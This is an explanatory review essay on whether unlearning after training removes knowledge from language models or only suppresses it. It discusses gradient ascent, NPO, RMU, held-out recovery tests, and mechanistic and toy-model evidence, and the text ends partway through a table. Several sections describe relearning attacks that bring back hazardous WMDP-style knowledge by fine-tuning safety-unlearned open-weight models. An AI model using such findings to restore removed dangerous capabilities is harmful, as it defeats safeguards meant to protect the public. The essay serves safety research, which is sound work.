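# Can unlearning after training remove knowledge from a language model, or only suppress it?

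## Suppression, removal and the two positions

Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model lose a chosen part of what it learned and keep the rest. In a large language model, that part might be one person's private details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are set mainly during pretraining, when the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Pretraining is usually followed by fine-tuning, which consists of shorter rounds of training on smaller datasets.

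Privacy law was an early motive for unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites European and Californian statutes that let people demand the deletion of their data, including data used in training. The surest way to comply is data filtering, which means removing the unwanted material from the pretraining data and training the model again from scratch. This is usually too expensive for a large model, and post-hoc gradient-based unlearning is a less expensive alternative. It changes the finished model's weights in gradient steps, small adjustments that each lower some loss function, until the chosen knowledge no longer appears.

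Unlearned knowledge often comes back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) state in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo current methods. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, although some services also let customers fine-tune. Researchers agree that the problem is common but disagree about whether it comes from the general approach of editing a trained network or from the particular methods tried so far.

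### The unlearning objective

A developer who wants to unlearn something first collects two sets of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. In privacy work the two sets are literal portions of the training data. In safety work, as Lee and colleagues note, they are usually stand-ins, such as a few thousand documents on virology and some ordinary web text. The developer then picks an objective, the loss function that the unlearning steps minimise. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give its general form:

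$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the loss that moves the model away from the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the loss that keeps its behavior on the retain set stable, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. $\mathcal{L}_r$ is either the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set.

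The oldest choice for the forget term is gradient ascent. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training in reverse, which is meant to undo training, has no natural stopping point because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that an example the model already gets wrong still produces a gradient of roughly constant size, so the weights keep changing long after there is anything to gain. In a language model, general abilities collapse and the model starts to write gibberish.

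Gradient difference adds a counterweight, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta).$$

Both losses on the right are standard next-token losses, and with $\alpha = 0$ the formula is gradient ascent again.

Zhang and colleagues' own proposal, negative preference optimization (NPO), slows the collapse by changing the forget term. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones:

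$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the probability the model now gives the answer $y$, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient of the loss gives the gradient ascent step for each example, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This weight is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable. With $\beta=1$, an answer at a hundredth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.02, so it has little effect on further training. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight approaches 1 for any $r$ and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

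The change helped a good deal on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Experimenters first fine-tune a model on the biographies, then try to remove them. Earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of the data, while NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting half of it.

All of these forget terms depend on the weights only through $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability the model assigns to particular text after particular prompts. Any change to the weights that lowers those probabilities lowers the loss, whether or not it deletes the knowledge.

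### Suppression and removal

Suppression means that the model no longer shows the knowledge, but its weights still hold enough of it for someone to recover it with little effort. Removal means that recovering the knowledge takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. The natural comparison is an oracle model, which was trained from the start without the unwanted data. A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how fast the knowledge returns, in steps, examples or tokens. *DETER* (2026), for example, counts how many tokens of biomedical text each model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning it takes to give it an unwanted capability. On these definitions, suppression and removal lie on a continuum, and a method can move a model part of the way from one to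 the other.

Most published scores do not measure relearning. In safety work the usual score comes from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled thousands of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them does not give anyone instructions for causing harm. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, though a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows.

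A low score is reasonable evidence that a model lacks the knowledge if nobody has tampered with it. The evidence is much weaker if somebody has pushed the model towards low scores, because it can reach chance level either by losing the facts or by learning to recognise the topic and answer badly. Ren and colleagues collect evidence that gradient ascent teaches the model to recognise the topic and answer badly. A TOFU model unlearned this way usually invents a wrong answer to a forgotten question, yet Schwarzschild and colleagues got the right answer by giving it only part of the question. Another group compared the model's internal activations for authors it was meant to forget, authors it was meant to keep and authors it had never seen. The activations for the unseen and retained authors were close together, while those for the forgotten authors formed a distant cluster. If the model had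 lost the forgotten authors, their activations should have resembled those for the unseen authors.

A perfect match with the oracle's outputs would not settle whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed either, because Lee and colleagues trained a model to that standard and it still relearned much faster than the oracle did.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, think the vocabulary is partly to blame. They would reserve "unlearning" for deleting the influence of a specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without that data, and call most other uses of the word suppression, editing or alignment. They argue that under the current loose usage, a model can score well on a benchmark for not disclosing something even if nobody has checked whether it resembles a retrained model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses the word more broadly but distinguishes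 behavioural suppression, partial weakening of internal representations, and true removal. It classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression.

Relearning tests can be misleading if the tester fine-tunes on the facts that the model was supposed to lose, because the model may simply be learning them again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which makes unlearning look less effective than it was. Comparing the model with an oracle model given the same fine-tuning would correct for this, but the oracle requires a second pretraining run.

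### The held-out recovery test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to avoid needing the oracle. They start from a strict definition, under which unlearning has removed an answer $Y$ if the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, share no information with it, or $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$. For example, if the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way according to which year is correct.

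They approximate that quantity with an attack called held-out recovery. They take a collection of independent facts, split it at random into T and V, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the model on T alone and measure its accuracy on V. Knowing the facts in T doesn't help the model guess those in V, so any fact in V that it recovers must have been in the weights all along, rather than retaught by the fine-tuning.

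The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Three datasets covered facts from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU (grouped by subject so that the groups shared little), and a version of WMDP without its overlapping questions. Each dataset had splits of 157 questions, four used as T and one as V. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, to check whether the model had lost the fact itself rather than one wording of it. They tried gradient difference, training on random incorrect answers, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disturbs the model's internal activations on forget-set text. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. For the attack, they tried a range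 of learning rates and kept the best result.

They report the outcome as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so gains from practice with the question format do not count as recovery. For facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. On the historical dates, the facts in V were still largely recoverable after RMU was applied at a strength that reduced retained accuracy to 25%, no better than guessing.

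The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because random guessing also gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. The margin over guessing would then be 27.8 points, compared with 35 for the original model, so the attack would still have recovered about four fifths of the margin, and with it most of the knowledge.

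Results differed on a fourth dataset, for which Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years and fine-tuned them into the model before unlearning them. RMU again only hid the facts, but with gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Accuracy after retraining must therefore also have been below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model never exposed to the birthdays could reach after the same retraining. According to a correction in Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an earlier version of this dataset gave some names two birthdays, which made the facts look recoverable.

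So gradient steps from trained weights apparently did remove facts here, ones that a short round of fine-tuning had recently added. Deeb and Roger suspect that the network stores such facts more superficially than facts from pretraining. They tested this on only one dataset, but the finding casts doubt on whether benchmarks like TOFU, where NPO succeeded, show how well a method unlearns what a model learned in pretraining.

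The test is better at detecting suppression than at confirming removal. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might recover T and leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case of this kind by fine-tuning birthdays into the first half of the layers, then unlearning some of them using only the second half. Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays from 35% back up to 83%. This result supports the test, but a better way of hiding facts might still defeat it. The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't work for skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next.

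The 88% figure is from 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B and found a similar result for RMU. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on T raised it back to 54.6%. With some newer methods in the same comparison, accuracy recovered far less.

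### Three claims in the word "inherent"

People who call suppression inherent to unlearning can mean at least three things, and different experiments would count against each.

The *output claim* is that a loss computed only from the text a model produces can change only that text. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) argues that cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss, confines unlearning to suppressing particular answer strings, while the underlying knowledge is entangled with much else in the network. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly conjectures that the last stage of the network stops producing the sensitive text while the hidden states before it still carry the knowledge. If the output claim fully explained the problem, objectives that act on internal activations should solve it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* doubts that existing ones do, since they tend to assume that the knowledge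 sits in a few identifiable places.

The *small-update claim* is that unlearning leaves the weights close to where they began, because it is brief and has to spare the model's other abilities, so most of what they encoded is still there. Evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) unlearned particular training images until accuracy on them was around 50%, then fine-tuned only on the retain set, which included none of those images. Accuracy on the forgotten images went back to nearly 100%, while a classifier retrained from scratch without them stayed at 50%. Models whose weights had moved farther from the original were more resistant to relearning. On this view, any loss might work if it moves the weights far enough.

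The strongest claim is the *starting-weights claim*, that no gradient method that begins from trained weights can remove knowledge. It needs two qualifications to be plausible. First, unlimited further training on other material would presumably overwrite almost anything, so the claim has to be limited to methods that use much less compute than retraining. Second, the birthdays result suggests that it has to be limited to knowledge from pretraining. The qualified claim is still sweeping, and it would be refuted by a single method that used modest compute and made a pretrained model relearn as slowly as an oracle. It implies suitably restricted versions of the other two claims, but neither of them implies it or the other, because a loss on activations can produce a small update and a loss on outputs can produce a large one.

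### The two positions

Much of the case that suppression is inherent comes from people working on alternatives to unlearning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who filter pretraining data, argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that training applied after pretraining persistently fails to change a model's stored knowledge deeply enough to prevent recovery. They cite Jain and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning typically learns a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Their main evidence is that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer undo existing safeguards, whereas their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps. This shows that filtering beat the methods available in 2025, but it does not rule out a gradient method that could match it, and O'Brien and colleagues qualify their claim with "typically". Ren and colleagues also lean towards the view that suppression is inherent,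 reasoning that a network stores knowledge in an entangled form across millions or billions of parameters, but they leave open whether true removal is possible.

On the other side, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, call the impasse "methodological" and say that robust forgetting is achievable. They argue that earlier researchers kept adjusting the objective without examining where in the network's representations the edit lands. They say the standard methods edit the same directions that an attacker's fine-tuning restores. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Others on this side hope to succeed with losses on activations or training against simulated attackers. Roger does not think removal is impossible either, and suggests training on false facts or using a better understanding of networks to reverse memorisation.

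Lee and colleagues partly support both positions. Like the pessimists, they hold that fine-tuning a trained model on outputs is probably not enough to remove knowledge. But they also report that removal is possible through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher), if the student starts from random weights. Whether this counts as unlearning the old model or building a new one is partly a matter of taste, but either way it takes substantial compute.

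The table shows what each position implies. I use the starting-weights claim, with its two qualifications, as the first position because the weaker claims allow that the problem could be fixed.

| | Suppression is inherent | Current methods are at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed against an oracle model | The unlearned model relearns much faster, whatever the method | A good enough method closes the gap |
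| Changing the objective | Alters how the model hides the knowledge; may slow relearning, but never to the oracle's pace | Can slow relearning to near the oracle's pace with little damage to other abilities |
| Changing the starting weights | Essential: only fresh or badly damaged weights allow removal | Useful, but not necessary |
| Model size | The gap persists at every size, and may widen if larger networks store knowledge more redundantly | No fixed trend; the gap depends on how well the method scales |

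The comparison with an oracle is the most informative of these, but it also takes the most resources. Comparing a new method with older ones, as Sondej and colleagues do with five, is easier, but a method can beat all five and still leave a model that relearns far faster than an oracle would. Success without fresh weights would distinguish the two positions, whereas success with fresh weights is expected under both.

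The row on size is the most speculative. Ren and colleagues cite one relevant finding, by To and colleagues, who extracted supposedly forgotten knowledge more easily from larger models. But To and colleagues used adversarial prompts, and these may work on a large model for reasons that have little to do with how fast it would relearn.

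## The argument that small updates cannot erase what pretraining spread through the weights

The small-update claim says that unlearning leaves most of a network's knowledge in place because the weights barely move. By itself, this does not explain why the knowledge disappears from the outputs, or why so little fine-tuning brings it back. The usual explanation adds a view of how networks store facts. Step by step, the argument runs:

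1. Pretraining stores a fact in many places, and those places also serve other knowledge.
2. Unlearning changes the weights only a little.
3. The cheapest small change that lowers the unlearning loss is one that blocks access to the fact.
4. So the stored fact survives, and relearning only has to remove the block.

### Three weights and a gate

A toy network with three weights shows how the steps fit together. Suppose its output for one fact is

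$$z = g\,(k_1 + k_2).$$

The weights $k_1$ and $k_2$ are two places that store the fact, and $g$ is a gate that sets how much of the stored content reaches the output. Before unlearning, $g=1$ and $k_1=k_2=3$, so $z=6$. Unlearning lowers $z$ by gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The gate's effect is $k_1+k_2=6$, while each store's effect is $g=1$. A step of size 0.15 gives

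$$g = 1 - 0.15\times 6 = 0.10,\qquad k_1=k_2 = 3 - 0.15\times 1 = 2.85,\qquad z = 0.10\times 5.70 = 0.57.$$

The output has dropped by about 90%, but each store has lost only 5%. A relearning step of the same size in the opposite direction raises $g$ to 0.955 and each store to 2.865, which brings $z$ back to about 5.47. An oracle model with a working gate and empty stores ($g=1$, $k_1=k_2=0$) reaches only 0.30 after the same step.

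The stores would survive even if the steps were infinitely small instead of coarse. The quantity $(k_1+k_2)^2-2g^2$ would then stay constant at 34, so the stores would still add up to $\sqrt{34}\approx 5.83$ when the gate reached zero. Each step changes the stores less as $g$ shrinks, so closing the gate protects them.

This result depends heavily on the starting values, though. Let $g=6$ and $k_1=k_2=0.5$, which also gives $z=6$. Each store now has six times the gate's effect. A step of size 0.075 cuts each store to 0.05, hardly changes the gate, and leaves $z$ at 0.59. One relearning step brings the output back to 5.87, but one step also brings an oracle with $g=6$ and empty stores to 5.40. By the relearning standard the fact is nearly gone, even though the weights moved a shorter distance than in the first case (0.64 against 0.92). The simplest objection to the argument is therefore that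 a small update can destroy stored content if it mostly changes the stores.

The result would be almost the same if the fact were in a single store of 6 instead of two places, with $z=0.585$ after unlearning. When there are more copies, a smaller step is enough to block the fact. With ten stores of 3, the gate's effect is 30, so a step of 0.03 brings the gate down to 0.10, and each store shrinks by 1% instead of 5%.

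The example also leaves out the retain set. If other knowledge depended on the gate, closing it would raise the retain loss. So the argument holds only if real networks contain gates that are specific to the forgotten topic and easier to change than the stores. This is an assumption of the toy example, and only experiments on real networks can test it.

### Storage in many places

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers a model needs to recall a fact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the representation of the name through only some of the layers, and filled the skipped layers with activations from a matching prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

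They tested 2,000 facts in each model. A minimal route, meaning one from which they could remove no more layers, averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input embedding as a step. When they extended the search into later layers, they found a second working route for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports another kind of redundancy, in which different parameters support the same fact when the task changes. Unlearning with one question format may therefore miss some of the parameters that support the fact in another.

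The routes that Hochman and colleagues describe are evidence about how a model computes, and only indirectly about how it stores knowledge. Hochman and colleagues caution that a model may never use the second route in normal operation, and that this route could be a remnant of training. Their caution would matter less for relearning, since fine-tuning might activate an unused route.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence against this argument. It ranks the weights of Pythia-1B, a small open model, by their influence on passages that the model had memorised. Setting the top 0.02% to zero, or about 200,000 weights, almost stopped the model from reciting the passages. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, removing the right number of weights had this effect and left predictions on control text intact. This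 suggests that the passages are stored in a few places, but reciting a passage word for word is a narrower ability than knowing a fact that people can ask about in many ways. Most of the weights were also in the attention layers, which researchers generally think move information around more than they store it. Removing them may therefore have blocked the output without erasing what was stored, as setting the toy's gate to zero would.

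### How far unlearning moves the weights

Unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, which usually makes small changes to a model's weights. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that the learning rate in fine-tuning is often one to three orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured the straight-line distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning on the TOFU benchmark. In Llama 3.2 1B, four gradient methods moved the weights by 0.57 to 0.88, while pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, moved them by 81 to 121.

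The updates are small, at least compared with pruning, but moving the weights further does not reliably make a model harder to retrain. In the 3B version of Llama 3.2, NPO moved the weights by 1.5 and an older pruning method moved them by 192, yet the pruned model recovered about twice as much under relearning attacks. Across 30 unlearned models, distance had a rank correlation of −0.36 with recovery, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with less recovery. Chen and colleagues devised a score that is high when an update falls on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, and its correlation with recovery was −0.78.

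Chen and colleagues use gradients to explain why an unlearning edit can survive later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates that weight's input. If an edit falls on weights whose inputs are active mainly on forgotten material, later fine-tuning on retained material leaves it in place. They concede that this protection weakens when the attacker also has some of the forgotten material.

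They also built a pruning method on this idea and tried it on pretrained knowledge. In Qwen2.5 14B, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retained data did not raise it again. After RMU, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. Pruning also sharply lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 78.8% to 66.8%. This is good evidence that the place of an edit matters as well as its size. But it does not show that a small update can destroy pretrained knowledge, because pruning changed the weights a lot and the remaining 42.9% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

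### Evidence that unlearning blocks access

The "wrapper" that O'Brien and colleagues cite comes from Jain and colleagues' experiments on small transformers, the type of network used for language models. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in strings, almost always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, on strings that always had one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one, and it seems to have done something close to that. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model counted a poorly, but pruning just 5 to 15 neurons, which were the wrapper, restored the old skill and damaged the new one.

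They also retrained such models to count a again. This took between 100 and 1,000 steps if the model had plenty of practice with b in pretraining, and about 3,000 if it had not. A comparison model that initially knew only how to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The old skill was therefore much easier to revive in models that had plenty of practice with b, while the others needed only somewhat fewer steps than the comparison model.

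A more realistic test used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues pretrained them on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control had never seen twists in pretraining. Most of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists fairly often before the retraining began, which makes their later scores hard to compare. Two of them started level with the control, with twists in 12% of stories:

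| Steps of retraining | Two fine-tuned models | Control without twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, though the control eventually caught up. Most of the findings, however, concern gentle fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues found that at higher learning rates, fine-tuning sometimes altered the underlying computation, and they could read less of the old skill from the model's activations.

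In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked where the block is in a large model. They used a common description of the MLP, the part of each layer that seems to hold most factual knowledge. In this description, an MLP contains many value vectors, which carry content, and computes a coefficient for each one, which sets how strongly that content contributes to the output. The coefficients resemble the toy's gate, and the value vectors resemble its stores.

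Hong and colleagues unlearned ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, from each of two 7B models. They then put components of the original model back into the unlearned one, five layers at a time, and scored how well this restored the original's outputs, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Restoring the value vectors gave a score below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave more than 0.9. They concluded that unlearning changes how the model retrieves its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the value vectors.

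The patching results are weaker evidence than they look. With the toy's gate at 0.10, restoring both stores to 3 gives an output of 0.60, whether unlearning had left them at 2.85 or wiped them out. So the near-zero score for value vectors does not show whether they were intact. The problem with the coefficient result is that the original model has already recalled the answer by its last layers, so copying its coefficients from those layers may carry the answer into the unlearned model. Relearning tests on held-out facts avoid this problem because they copy nothing from the original.

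A year later, *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked for the block in individual neurons. The paper measured each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive contribution means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one means that it makes the answer less likely. When common methods were used to unlearn facts about celebrities, the main change was that negative contributions grew, because some neurons had come to inhibit the answer. If the facts had been deleted, the positive contributions should have shrunk instead.

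Other findings from different angles fit the same picture:

- *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared hidden states before and after unlearning, on facts added by fine-tuning. They were nearly identical through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only towards the end.
- *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) covered six methods and three models. Its experimenters recovered much of the forgotten knowledge by emphasising keywords in the prompt, with no change to the weights.
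- Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which updating randomly chosen regions of a network worked as well as updating the regions thought to hold the knowledge. That makes sense if a block can go almost anywhere.

All this is good evidence that common methods block access, but much weaker evidence that they have to. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages growth in the inhibiting contributions, then fine-tuned on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested the rest. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy came back to 48% with plain gradient difference and to 15% with the penalty. In Qwen 2.5 3B, it came back to 28% and 5%. With three tenths of the facts, though, the Qwen model recovered to 29% despite the penalty, and on Llama, plain NPO did nearly as well, at 19% against 14% with the penalty. Still, if penalizing one kind of block reduces recovery this much, then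 blocking is partly a consequence of the loss the developer chose.

### Whether the stored fact survives

A language model can lose access to a fact without being trained to unlearn it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned new facts one after another. For some facts learned from repeated statements, the models later answered no questions correctly, and often gave the newest fact instead. Yet the log-probability of a sentence stating the older fact kept about 69% of the gain measured straight after the model learned it.

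This evidence doesn't establish that the content always survives. A higher log-probability for one sentence may reflect familiar wording as well as usable knowledge, and later training did weaken the signal. In the toy model, the stores also lose something at every step while the gate is open. The argument requires that enough survives for relearning to take much less training than learning from nothing. Deeb and Roger's 88% recovery rates are better evidence for this than any of the internal measurements, although they cover only the methods tested.

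### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

If the argument is right, facts that a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning should be easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining, because another small update may be enough to reverse the one that added them. Deeb and Roger's results on fictional birthdays fit this prediction, and so do two later comparisons on models that take images as well as text.

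In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-13B unlearn either 50 fictional people they had just taught it or 20 celebrities it already knew. They used gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model, and NPO, all of which lowered accuracy on the targets. Unlearning the fictional people lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

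Part of that difference may be due to LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Kawakami and colleagues used it for the fictional people but do not mention it for the celebrities. If the added weights hold the new facts, unlearning can cancel them there without changing the rest of the model.

Kawakami and colleagues also let gradient ascent change both the language model and the component that feeds images into it. Accuracy on questions with a photograph of the target fell from 78% to 10%, but accuracy on text questions fell only from 77% to 35%. General ability hardly suffered, whereas it fell by about a third when they changed the language model alone. They suspect that changing both merely broke the link between the face and the facts. The image component behaved much like the toy's gate.

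In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then unlearned each group with the same NPO settings. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, performance on the fine-tuned facts dropped sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the forget set), but it declined much more slowly on the pretrained facts.

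They also derive a minimum cost for unlearning pretrained knowledge. Let $\gamma$ be the required drop in the model's score on the target. Under their assumptions, the score on other, held-out knowledge falls by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

where $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The formula follows if the weights have to move at least $\gamma/K$ to achieve the drop, and if a move of length $d$ costs at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$ on other knowledge. For fine-tuned facts the minimum is zero, because the developer can simply go back to the earlier weights.

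The weak point is the assumption that moving the weights damages other knowledge. A large network may have many directions in which the weights can move with almost no such damage. Along those directions $\mu$ would be close to zero and the bound would disappear, so the result comes close to assuming that the target is entangled with everything else. It also covers only the damage done during unlearning, not how fast the target would return.

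Both comparisons measure forgetting and its side effects, but a fact that quickly disappears from the outputs may only be suppressed. They still add to the doubts the birthdays result raised about benchmarks like TOFU. However, they do not show which feature of pretraining makes the difference. Pretraining comes earlier and lasts longer, but it also presents a fact in many wordings, alongside related facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) argues that the way the training data encode a fact may strongly affect how hard it is to unlearn. If so, a fact taught in enough different ways during fine-tuning might behave much like one learned in pretraining.

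### Knowledge that shares structure with what the model keeps

The evidence that forgotten and retained knowledge share the same places in a model was long indirect, because researchers had varied the data or the unlearning method but not the degree of sharing. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the degree of sharing by training six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, each with a different degree of separation between biology and everything else.

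In every layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units were reserved for biology. During the separating phase of training, biology articles could update only these reserved weights. A random tenth of the other articles trained the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. The six models spent the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training in this phase. On three measures of the final hidden states, biology grew more distinct from the retained topics as the phase lengthened, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

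Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from all six models and compared the damage to retained knowledge at the same level of forgetting. With either a weighted form of gradient ascent or RMU, the damage was about four times as large in the ordinary model as in the most separated models. With the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, which pushes the weights away from their starting point while training on the retain set, it was only 1.3 times as large, and the error ranges overlapped.

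Since the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, the difference must come from the models. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed more than the degree of sharing. The procedure also steers biology knowledge into a small group of weights, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of sharing from the effect of storing knowledge in fewer places. The models are also very small by current standards.

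The result helps explain why unlearning updates stay small. A developer has to stop when the damage to other abilities becomes unacceptable, which happens early in an entangled model. Less damage would allow larger updates, but if the loss rewards blocking, those updates might only strengthen the block. The experiment measured damage but not relearning, so it doesn't show whether the separated models would relearn biology more slowly.

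## What small networks and proofs show

A single counterexample, even in a small network, would refute the claim that no gradient method can remove knowledge from trained weights. Small networks also avoid a weakness in much of the evidence so far, which infers what a model stores from how it behaves. Researchers can sometimes read stored knowledge directly from the weights of a two-layer network, and in simpler models they can prove how an update will affect it.

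### Clauses in the weights

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. A typical formula had 16 on/off inputs in four groups of four, called clauses. The network had to output yes if all the inputs of at least one clause were on. Each clause stands in for a concept. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of particular clauses and push the output towards yes. Others respond to stray inputs that don't complete a clause, and push it towards no. The first-layer weights therefore show which clauses the network has learned.

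They tried three ways of making a network lose a clause. The first was gradient ascent on examples of the clause. The second, the task-vector method, fine-tuned a copy of the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original's weights. The third, distillation, trained a student network from random starting weights, using only data without the clause. They tuned each method so that the network never recognised the target clause but still recognised the others.

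After gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the clause was still visible in the weights that encoded it, which pointed in almost the same direction as before. Their average cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. The distance for the distilled network was about 1, but this is weak evidence of removal. A network trained from a new random start would probably also have a distance of about 1, even if it had learned every clause, because its neurons would take on different roles.

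Fine-tuning provides better evidence. The table shows how often the networks relearned to recognise at least 80% of the clause's examples within 60 epochs, and the median number of epochs this took. In these formulas, no two clauses shared an input.

| Fine-tuning data | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
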